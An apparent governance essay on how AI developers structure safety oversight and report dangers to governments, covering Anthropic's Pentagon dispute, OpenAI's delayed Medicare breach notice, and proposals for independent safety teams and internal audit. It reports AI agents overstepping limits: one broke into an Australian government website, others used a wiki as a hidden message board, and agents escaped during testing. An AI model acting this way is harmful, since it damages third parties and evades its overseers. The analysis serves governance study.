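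The trust gained some smaller powers in April 2026, when Anthropic changed its scaling policy. The trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Anthropic also needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers, whereas the policy had previously required only consultation. These powers may be more useful than the right to replace directors, because trustees can use them often and without causing a conflict with the company.

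The timing of the outside reviews limits their value. The chief executive and the scaling officer normally send the trust a Risk Report after approving it, and the reviewers then have 30 days to comment. By then the company may already have released the model. Anthropic has said it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

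## Dealing with governments: selling, lobbying and reporting dangers

Anthropic's trust, board and scaling officer all work inside the company. Other staff at AI developers sell to governments, lobby them or warn them of dangers. In three cases in 2026, one of these kinds of work interfered with another. Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon over a contract, OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about a break-in by one of its agents, and OpenAI's policy chief announced the company's safety talks with competitors.

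### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military was already using Claude in classified systems when its dispute with Anthropic began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (the administration calls it the Department of War), told his staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. His department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this sequence from the later court opinion.

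The Pentagon argues that it can't rely on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that the department's contractors include weapons developers, who need a model they may use for weapons. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relayed the interview, in which Michael described Anthropic's restrictions as covering weapons development and battlefield management in general, which is considerably broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account. Anthropic argues that it may limit how its product is used, that Congress wrote the law for hostile suppliers, and that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

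Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under this law was invalid and violated the company's right to free speech. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers risks from "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one.

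The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent, which neither court had found.

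On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The order remained in force in the meantime. Anthropic says its exclusion has lost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has assessed that figure.

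The two courts also disagreed about what Hegseth was reacting to. Lin found that the department wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The appeals court found no connection with the company's public advocacy and attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. If judges considering the same events and the same record cannot agree whether the government was punishing a company for its advocacy or responding to its refusal of a contract term, a developer's own staff can hardly predict which of their dealings with government will affect the others.

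A think tank aligned with President Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose when it urged the court not to rehear the case, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. An assessor who learns of this will realise that opponents can quote a candid report against the company in a dispute over sales, and she may be tempted to soften her next one. Separating her from the sales and policy teams removes pressure from her managers, but the temptation could remain because she still knows what the company has to lose.

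The model's safeguards raised a similar problem. The appeals court accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not access the model after delivery. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a normal protection against misuse, but this customer saw refusals as a product defect.

### Cooperation with the rest of the government

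The dispute's effect on Anthropic's security work with other agencies is less clear. In May, two months after the designation, Michael told CNBC that Claude Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software weaknesses. He said officials were handling it across the government. Michael is one of Anthropic's main opponents, so his remark is reasonably good evidence that the dispute had not ended all official interest in the model. But he did not say which agencies were working with the company or whether their testers were getting what they needed, and the situation may have changed after the September ruling.

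The surviving order covers the Pentagon's contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation and the steps other agencies took under it. The Energy Department, whose nuclear specialists had helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous conversations, was therefore legally free to keep working with the company. But its officials may have hesitated to work closely with a company that Hegseth was calling a security risk.

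Putting Anthropic's assessors in a separate department could have helped preserve technical contacts with the government, though it would not have protected the company from an order that covered all its products. A researcher who has no part in contract negotiations can keep discussing test results with government laboratories while lawyers argue about permitted uses. Officials also have less reason to suspect her of offering information in return for a better contract.

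### The Medicare notice

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on papers released to the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. Then, on 18 June (early on the 19th in Canberra), it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

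After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's security team reviewed old test and training runs, and by 12 August it had recorded the breach. On 1 September Sam Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and the breach did not come up. On 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the breach, the security team emailed an address that the public can use to report weaknesses in government websites.

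Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked that address once a day. Its staff read the message the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI had reported a "security vulnerability" in the agency's website and explained that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. The description was accurate, but a busy reader could have mistaken the email for an ordinary tip about a faulty website.

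The published accounts do not name the executive who approved the notice. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's legal and security teams prepared it and used AI for some of the wording. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had to explain it to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had acted as it did because staff wanted to establish more facts before contacting anyone (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), and because they regarded the breach as a technical matter and looked for "technical counterparties" (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

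If Kwon's account is right, the people who understood the breach sent the warning to a public inbox because they were so far removed from the people who knew the government. By his account, nobody suppressed the warning to protect a sale or influence a bill. The case therefore supports the argument for integration. It is still unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when he met Marles.

OpenAI had people who could reach ministers. Correspondence from the industry department, DISR (2026), shows that OpenAI's representative Kate Pounder emailed government staff in August 2025 about a forthcoming announcement and asked whether the minister, Tim Ayres, would like to comment. That December, OpenAI (2025) announced a national partnership programme, OpenAI for Australia, in the "Global Affairs" section of its website. Anyone working on these projects could have found out within an hour whom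 to call about a breach.

Policy staff might also have had reasons to delay the call. OpenAI wanted the government to use its tools, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had argued in Sydney in 2025 for more permissive copyright rules, according to Večernji list's *OpenAI odbio popustiti Australiji u sporu o autorskim pravima*. A policy manager preparing for a meeting on either subject could easily have persuaded herself that the security team needed two more weeks to investigate. So policy staff would have been useful for delivering the warning, but letting them decide when to send it would have been risky.

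### What OpenAI told parliament

Kwon apologised and told the committee that OpenAI now notifies the affected organisation immediately, even before it understands what has happened. The company had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, much faster than 29 days, but this was a single case and politicians were watching closely at the time. Kwon also said OpenAI would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

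He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The delay is more serious because the Australian government was relying entirely on OpenAI to tell it. By the time of the hearing, the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Altman declined to attend, but takes Kwon's seniority as a sign that OpenAI was serious about repairing the relationship.

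By then OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in Germany. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company's agents had used the site as a message board and that the company did not disclose this for weeks. By 5 September OpenAI had responded by promising a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). It had still not told the Australian government about a breach it had recorded more than three weeks earlier. Kwon told the committee that the company had been trying to develop a standard for its voluntary disclosures. A general standard was worth having, but the company could have sent a short warning without one.

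### When the policy chief announces safety work

On 15 September, five days after the email to Australia, Lehane was in Washington to meet lawmakers and told reporters there that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. In the same briefing, he said OpenAI favoured a federal framework from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and was open to a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks. He said of the bipartisan proposals in general that OpenAI would support "whatever we can get through", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

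Lehane was a sensible person to answer some of the questions the talks raised. Competitors who coordinate their work may break antitrust law, and he said OpenAI did not think the companies needed an exemption, though legislators were considering one. A safety researcher would probably have had little to say about this and could not have told Congress which bills the company would support.

But the briefing linked the safety talks to OpenAI's legislative aims, and listeners learned more about which bills OpenAI liked than about what the three companies had discussed or might do differently. Three days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and the day before the briefing, Trump had dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". Because the president was treating the warnings as a political campaign, the companies needed speakers whom listeners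 would not see as campaigners.

The policy function can also influence the content of safety work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If lobbyists lead its design, they may choose standards that will persuade Congress not to pass stricter ones. There is no evidence that this has happened, and OpenAI publicly supported federal legislation in September. Still, the technical staff who would have to apply the standards can better judge whether they would prevent an accident.

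A developer could divide such an announcement between two people. Its head of safety would explain, in writing and under her own name, what the companies had learned and what they had agreed to do. The policy chief could then cite her document when arguing for a bill. A lawmaker could compare his claims with hers, although she would still be an employee and therefore not impartial.

### Who does what

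OpenAI's job titles do not clearly separate lobbying governments from selling to them. In November 2026 The Intercept revealed that two Russian pranksters, one posing as the Ukrainian official Rustem Umerov, had video-called three members of OpenAI's national security staff. Mint's *Russian pranksters trick 3 senior OpenAI officials in 17-minute call* identifies them as Sasha Baker, head of national security policy; Caroline Zier, who leads strategic initiatives; and Ben Crampton, who leads national security work in Europe.

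They discussed what OpenAI might supply to Ukraine's military. According to Business Today's *Russian pranksters fooled 3 senior OpenAI officials*, Crampton said many senior people at the company were reluctant to get too involved in offensive uses, and that part of his team's job was to explain that offence and defence could be hard to tell apart. The team also mentioned an OpenAI model for fixing software weaknesses and a developing partnership with Ukraine's defence ministry.

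OpenAI confirmed that the call took place. Remarks on a prank call are weak evidence of company policy but better evidence of how staff understand their jobs. Employees with "policy" in their titles were exploring a military partnership with a foreign government and, by Crampton's account, arguing for wider military use. They would therefore be poor candidates to warn that government of a dangerous flaw in the model.

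OpenAI's civilian work mixes sales and policy in a similar way. In Australia, its head of policy and global affairs, Brent Thomas, spoke for the company about a workshop where public servants tried out its tools, IT Brief Australia reported. In a ministerial briefing from September 2025, Australia's Department of Finance expected OpenAI to raise the government's plan for using AI in the public service and the company's own engagement with government. In Chile, Altman signed an agreement with the science ministry to help modernise public administration. Opposition politician Gael Yeomans objected that a joint committee would let a supplier help define the state's needs before any tender, according to CNN Chile's *Diputada Yeomans (FA) oficia a ministra Lincolao tras acuerdo con OpenAI*.

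There are ordinary reasons for this. A government may prefer one contact who can discuss both its AI plans and the products that might serve them, and a small national office may have nobody else to send. These reasons apply much less to reports of danger, which are infrequent and need a specialist anyway.

Anthropic divided the work more clearly when it appeared before the committee in Sydney. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, testified that the company's search of its records had found no breaches of Australian government websites. Jeff Bleich, its special envoy, answered questions about copyright. The committee could question a technical manager about the search without wondering whether he was also negotiating over copyright. In the United States, Sarah Heck's policy team has also been separate from the red team since March 2026.

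Much less is public about which staff at AI developers deal with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The choice of contact matters because the institutes' testers need quick answers to technical questions, such as which safeguards are active on the version they have received. A policy team could pass the questions on to engineers, but it might also learn about a bad result early enough to prepare a defence. An engineer would answer faster but might not notice that a result needed to reach a minister. A developer could publicly name the team responsible and the executive it reports to without revealing anything about the tests.

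### A proposal for coordinated disclosure

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024) proposed a single system for telling the US government about newly discovered dangerous capabilities in AI models. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn about it.

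The reports would come from "finders", who include the developers and independent researchers. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. Congress would appoint a coordinator inside the US government to receive them all and pass the important ones to "defenders". These would mainly be government agencies, organised into working groups with a lead agency for each, but could also include AI companies, providers of computing power and other businesses. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible to prepare before the public finds out.

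A capability would trigger a report even if no one had misused it. O'Brien and colleagues started from the definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covers models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that enable powerful automated cyberattacks, and models that can evade human control through deception.

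The paper argues that this definition is too vague, and many of the experts interviewed agreed. A company afraid of liability might report every doubtful result and overwhelm the coordinator, while one unsure of its legal protection might report too little. The paper calls for precise thresholds for serious risk and a common vocabulary for ranking reports by urgency, like one that cybersecurity specialists use for software flaws. Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, so any new system would need a different legal basis.

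In one of their hypothetical cases, tests show that an unreleased model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and the developer use it to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos in April 2026, but the company chose which organisations received access. Under the proposal, a public agency would have helped identify the organisations that most needed it, including some that were unlikely to become paying customers.

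One problem with this plan, as the Pentagon dispute shows, is that a government coordinator may belong to the same administration that is punishing the company over a contract. Anthropic would then have to send its most worrying test results to a government that was arguing in court that the company's products were a security risk. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that finders have reasons not to report, and want Congress to give finders legal clarity. A rule forbidding officials to use the reports in procurement decisions would also help, though it would be hard to keep officials from being influenced by what they had read.

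The proposal covers test results, so it would apply only indirectly to an incident like the Medicare breach. But such a coordinator would have solved OpenAI's simplest problem in Australia, finding the right person to tell, because it would have one known address and staff who knew which agencies to alert. Each country would need its own coordinator, or an agreement with the others, because a US coordinator has no duty to protect Australian websites.

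### Who should own the channel

A developer also has to decide who sends the report. Besides the assessors and the policy team, its lawyers could do it. They know what the company must disclose, but they also have a duty to limit its liability and may prefer to wait for a complete account. In Australia, security staff and lawyers prepared the notice together, and it was late and badly addressed.

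The head of security should probably be responsible for reporting incidents to the government, and the chief assessor for reporting dangerous capabilities. Each should be able to send a report without permission from sales, policy or the chief executive. The deadline would start when staff discovered the problem, so that an unfinished investigation could not delay the first warning. Lawyers could correct the report within that deadline. The policy team would keep a list of government contacts and make sure that somebody answered those numbers at night.

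Sales and policy staff should receive the report when the government does. If they saw it earlier, they could press for softer wording. They still need to see it because they might otherwise contradict it in their own meetings.

Early reports will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm could waste an agency's time, and a leaked report could reveal a weakness to criminals before anyone had repaired it. Keeping first messages short, with few technical details, would reduce the risk from leaks, and follow-up reports could correct mistakes. Kwon accepted the drawback of incomplete information when he told parliament that it was better to inform people early.

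Before he meets a foreign government, the chief executive should also know what his company has reported. If OpenAI had followed such a procedure in August 2026, the breach would have been on Altman's briefing sheet when he met Marles, and by then the Australian agencies could have been repairing their website for two weeks.

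## The proposal to model safety teams on independent agencies

An assessor who can warn the government without permission may still be fired for doing so. To protect against this, Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed in October 2024 that safety teams inside AI companies get some of the protections that US law has given to independent agencies, which are government bodies whose leaders the president may dismiss only for good cause.

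### Independence at two levels

Caputo wrote while OpenAI was planning its restructuring. Almost half of its safety researchers had left since the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. Caputo concluded that independent directors are ineffective unless the teams below them are also independent. He also cited Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who had argued that a chief executive can get rid of any internal team unless the company's basic structure contains a power to counterbalance him. On this view, the team relies on the board for its authority and provides the information the board needs.

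His main model is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A president who controlled it might overheat the economy before every election and leave the damage for later. The Fed's governors therefore serve staggered 14-year terms, so no president can quickly replace them all. The president can remove them only for cause. The Fed funds itself from interest on the government securities it owns, so it does not depend on Congress for a budget.

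Caputo proposed that OpenAI's board ratify appointments to the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, where the rules had only required the leadership to consult the board. Members would be protected from removal. A fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work, so that they could stand up to the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods. The teams would report directly to the board. Caputo thought Anthropic and Google DeepMind could create similar structures.

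These changes cover most of the levers of independence but not decision authority, because the proposal gives the team no veto over a launch. Caputo also left several practical questions open, including who would decide whether there was cause to remove someone and how large the fund should be.

### How much of the diagnosis still holds

Caputo mainly objected that OpenAI's chief executive appointed the group, even though the board needed the group's reports to check the chief executive. If the Preparedness team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. He somewhat overstated the board's dependence on the group at first, because directors still received the team's monthly report, but his description has been more accurate since OpenAI dropped that report in April 2025.

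OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decisions and no longer has to consult the board on appointments to the group. The responsibilities section of OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework adds no protection for assessors' jobs or budgets. The group does have the final say on whether the 2025 rules apply to a model when this is unclear. The same rules let any employee ask for a summary of test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This makes a suppressed warning a little more likely to be discovered, if an employee asks for the summary.

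Caputo was too pessimistic about the board. He expected the change to a for-profit structure to weaken the nonprofit's oversight, but the attorneys general made the safety committee's power to halt releases a condition of that change. Zico Kolter also testified that the committee twice formally requested delays, which suggests that a committee of directors can achieve something on its own.

The directors may get a second source of information. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its source code, monitoring systems and researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This would help the committee most if the organisations could brief it without going through management.

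### A worked example of a protected fund

The figures below are illustrative, and the company is imaginary. It has annual revenue of $40 billion and spends $20 billion a year on computing for research and training. Its safety team has 50 people, each costing $1 million a year including benefits and office costs, and uses 1% of the company's computing. An endowment, a sum invested to produce permanent income, can pay out 4% a year after inflation without shrinking.

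Salaries cost $50 million a year, which an endowment of $1.25 billion would cover at a 4% annual payout. Computing costs $200 million a year and needs a further $5 billion. Suppose that over the next two years revenue doubles, spending on computing triples and the team stays the same size.

| | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Company's revenue | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| Company's spending on computing | $20 billion | $60 billion |
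| Salaries for 50 staff | $50 million | $50 million |
| Team's computing, at 1% of the total | $200 million | $600 million |
| Team's total cost | $250 million | $650 million |
| Endowment needed | $6.25 billion | $16.25 billion |
| Income from 0.625% of revenue | $250 million | $500 million |

The original endowment of $6.25 billion would still pay out $250 million. After paying salaries, the team could afford only a third of 1% of the company's computing. Cheaper chips would not necessarily solve the problem, since the company would probably use them to train larger models, which cost more to test.

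A fixed share of revenue would keep up better, though the team would still be $150 million short. Such a share would also break Caputo's rule that the funding should not depend on the company's growth. If the team's warning delayed a launch and cost the company $1 billion in sales, the team would lose $6.25 million, more than six of its members cost.

An endowment is even less suitable for the continuous monitoring of AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If half of the imaginary company's computing in the first year went to models that needed such monitoring, the monitors would cost $2 billion a year, and endowing them would take $50 billion. OpenAI avoids the problem by making monitoring a condition of running the work.

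A better plan would be to endow the team's salaries and guarantee it a share of the company's computing. OpenAI's nonprofit could easily afford the $1.25 billion endowment, which is less than 1% of its stake in the company as Not For Private Gain valued it. The nonprofit would have to sell shares and invest the money elsewhere, or the fund would lose value whenever the company did. Promising two years' pay to anyone the company dismissed from the team would cost at most $100 million, but it would only protect people's livelihoods and would do nothing to keep the team's work going.

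The computing guarantee would also need a rule about timing. If the company launched four models a year and the team did all its testing in the two weeks before each launch, the team would need 6.5% of the company's computers during those weeks. It could not easily rent machines elsewhere, because copying an unreleased model to an outside data centre would give thieves another place to steal it from. The guarantee would therefore have to let the team use the company's own computers ahead of other staff, since extra funding would not solve the problem.

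### A board resolution is weaker than a statute

Congress wrote the Fed's protections into law, so a president who dislikes them must persuade Congress to change them. A company's board could protect its assessors by a vote and later remove the protection the same way. The board's membership can also change quickly, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Caputo acknowledges that institutions alone might not be enough and wants outside regulation as well.

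A developer can repair some of this weakness through an agreement with a state, like the one that protects the authority of OpenAI's safety committee. If the agreement covered the appointment and dismissal of a chief assessor, the board could not quietly abolish her protection.

An employment contract would help less. If a company breaks one, courts usually award the employee money rather than order the company to rehire her. A Fed governor has a stronger remedy, because a judge can keep her in office while she challenges her removal.

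OpenAI's history also shows that a rule against dismissal would be too narrow. The company moved Aleksander Madry to other work, reportedly gave Dylan Scandinaro a narrower job, and dissolved the Superalignment team. Assessors would need protection against involuntary transfers and the closure of their team as well. Congress can break up an independent agency, but it has to pass a law to do so, whereas a company can quickly reorganise a department.

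### What the courts have done to the model

Caputo's examples were the Fed and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He also warned that courts had been turning against independent agencies, and twenty months later the FTC's commissioners lost their protection from removal.

That protection had rested on a 1935 case, *Humphrey's Executor*, in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. The court later stopped extending that reasoning. It struck down similar protections for the single directors of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020 and the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2021, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*.

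In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The court held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that he must therefore be able to dismiss officials who exercise it for him, so that they answer to him and he answers to the public. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*.

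The reach of the decision is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The court did not decide whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under the head of a department or agency, from such removal. Their position is closer than a commissioner's to that of a safety team inside a company.

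In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court left the Fed's protection in place by five votes to four. The majority relied on the example of the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that Congress had shielded from presidential control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Fed is so far the only exception to the new rule for senior officials. One of Caputo's two examples therefore keeps its protection, but for historical reasons that have no equivalent at an AI company.

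The rulings don't prevent a company from adopting Caputo's proposal, since they concern the president's constitutional powers. But a chief executive could borrow the majority's reasoning and argue that a board can't fairly blame him for a disaster if he couldn't choose his own safety staff. Caputo's answer, which predates the ruling, is that a president, like an agency, is supposed to serve the public, whereas a company's profit motive can conflict with the public good. That makes the case for insulating staff stronger in a company than in government.

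This is a good answer, but somebody still needs to hold the assessor responsible if her work is careless. The chief executive should be able to ask the board to dismiss her, and the board should make the decision.

### Who judges the cause

The dispute over Fed governor Lisa Cook shows how much "for cause" depends on who applies it. Trump tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. She says he wants to force the Fed to cut interest rates. The Supreme Court required him to give her notice and a chance to respond, and held that whether a cause is valid depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to her duties. It did not decide whether the allegation was sufficient cause to remove her.

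Trump then formed a three-member committee, including his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, to hear the case. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the date of the committee's closed hearing. Cook has refused to attend, and her lawyer called the committee a "façade" for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

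A chief executive who wanted to remove an assessor could similarly look for an old expenses claim or a careless message to use as grounds for dismissal. The company should therefore limit "cause" to serious misconduct or neglect of duty, and give the assessor written reasons and time to reply. Non-executive directors could decide the case, or an outside arbitrator could do so if the directors are too close to the chief executive.

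Procedural rules can also preserve some independence when protection against dismissal fails. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of an agency's members to be present, or more than a simple majority to agree, before the agency acts. A company could likewise forbid the release of a dangerous model until its directors had had the assessor's own report for a week. The rule would still apply if the chief executive replaced the assessor with a friend, although the friend might write a milder report.

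### The cost in speed

Caputo concedes that the friction would make executives less able to act decisively, but developers already accept some delay when they choose it. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its new safety requirements slow model releases but give it more confidence to proceed. Under Caputo's proposal, executives would have less control over the delay, because they could not end an argument by replacing the people who disagreed with them.

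Caputo's protections suit decisions that can wait for a board meeting, such as whether a finished model is safe to sell, rather than emergencies during tests. NASA funds some of its engineers separately from the projects they check, so its experience offers evidence on how well this works.

### Later proposals

Caputo's essay seems to have drawn no published reply. Caputo (2025) later applied administrative law to the separate question of when people should delegate the work of governing AI to AI systems. Several later writers have proposed a supervised self-regulatory organisation, which would put the independent checkers outside the company.

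The model for these proposals is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them and can expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An article in Lawfare notes that the main developers except Elon Musk's xAI already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates their work on risk. But membership is voluntary, and the forum has no legal powers or government oversight. The Cato Institute suggests that accredited evaluators could test frontier models before release, monitor them afterwards and audit the developers' safety practices. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that the courts have weakened agencies and that this will leave more regulation to the industry itself.

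Lawfare, citing Bloomberg, reported in 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it.

Such a body would protect its examiners from dismissal more fully than Caputo's plan, because no developer's chief executive could fire them. Industry funding would also let it pay market wages, as *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* points out. The article concedes that the industry might capture the body, but argues that a formal public process would be better than the opaque lobbying companies already use to influence policy.

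After *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will, so he could put pressure on the AI regulator through them, perhaps during a dispute with a developer like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The examiners would also still need the developer's computers to test an unreleased model, and someone inside the company to tell them which results to ask for. An employee with Caputo's protections could tell them at less risk to her career.

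## The proposal for a risk function and an internal audit

Banks and most other listed companies already employ internal auditors, who can tell the directors what the executives have left out. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed that AI developers employ them too, and also make a senior executive responsible for risk. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, took the scheme from the three lines model of corporate risk management.

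### Who belongs in each line

The first line is the people who make and sell the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second line is a risk function, which is still part of management and both helps and monitors the first line. The third line is the internal auditors, who report to the board.

At an AI developer, responsibility for risk would start with the researcher leading a project or the manager of a product, and end with the chief technology officer or chief scientist. Schuett advises against dividing this responsibility among several executives, because that dilutes it. This arrangement should appeal to OpenAI's executives, who want safety work close to research. Product managers could not leave risk to another department, and safety engineers could keep working with the people training the model.

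A chief risk officer would run the risk function and report to both the chief executive and a board risk committee. Her staff, including risk managers and lawyers, would write procedures, train researchers and keep count of incidents.

The head of internal audit tells the directors how far they can trust the chief risk officer's account of how large a risk is. If she reports that a new model gives no serious help with a pathogen, for example, the auditor might add that her staff spent too little time testing the model to know. Directors need this second opinion because most of them work part-time and get their information from executives.

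### Building safeguards and judging them

Security work and dual-use assessment don't fit the scheme well, because the same people often build a safeguard and judge whether it works. Schuett thinks developers should generally avoid giving the risk function's duties to their existing safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A safety team that has spent six months training a model to refuse dangerous requests will also find it hard to report that the training failed.

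The same problem affects tests of what a model can do. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, observed that the people developing a model often run its evaluations during training and may play down a worrying result, consciously or not. Before release, a separate team may test the model again with questions the developers have not seen.

A developer could divide the work as follows.

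| Danger | Research, product and security engineers | Risk function | Internal auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | Build and run the access controls | Set the standard and question exceptions | Hire outsiders to attempt a theft |
| Escape of an agent under test | Set up the test and watch it | Challenge weaker safeguards and restarts | Stage an alarm and see who responds |
| Dangerous capabilities | Test the model during training | Repeat the main tests with new questions | Check that the board received both results |
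| Misuse by customers | Build the filters | Try to get past them before release | Check that engineers fixed the known gaps |

Suppose a developer has a filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens. The team that built it reports that it misses one dangerous request in 1,000. Testers in the risk function write their own requests, without showing them to the builders, and find that it misses one in 50.

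The testers report the failures but do not redesign the filter, because they would then be judging their own work in the next test. The builders may reply that some of the requests were harmless. The chief risk officer sends both figures to the chief executive and the board's risk committee and explains the disagreement. A few months later, an auditor picks several past launches and checks whether the testers wrote new requests, whether any tester had helped build the filter, and whether the directors saw both figures.

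A separate risk function costs more than having one team do everything, and some knowledge is lost because the builders know the filter's weak points best. The risk function could therefore ask the builders to suggest attacks, as long as someone else runs them and scores the results.

Security work is harder to divide because responders have to act before a second team can form an opinion. In OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, engineers would still have built the environment and responded to alarms. But a security specialist in the risk function could have questioned the weakened safeguards beforehand and the decision to restart on 7 July 2026, since there was time to debate both.

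Under Schuett's scheme, she could probably only have objected. He places company lawyers in the second line if they only advise, and in the first if they are responsible for ensuring compliance. By the same logic, an assessor with a veto would belong in the first line, with the people running the risk. So the scheme, like Caputo's proposal, would give the board more information without giving anyone below it the power to stop a launch.

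A developer could depart from the model and let the specialist refuse a restart. She would then share the blame for any test she allowed, and the auditors would have to examine her decisions as well as the engineers'. Those drawbacks seem acceptable, because engineers would need somebody else's permission before a risky restart.

### What auditors would examine

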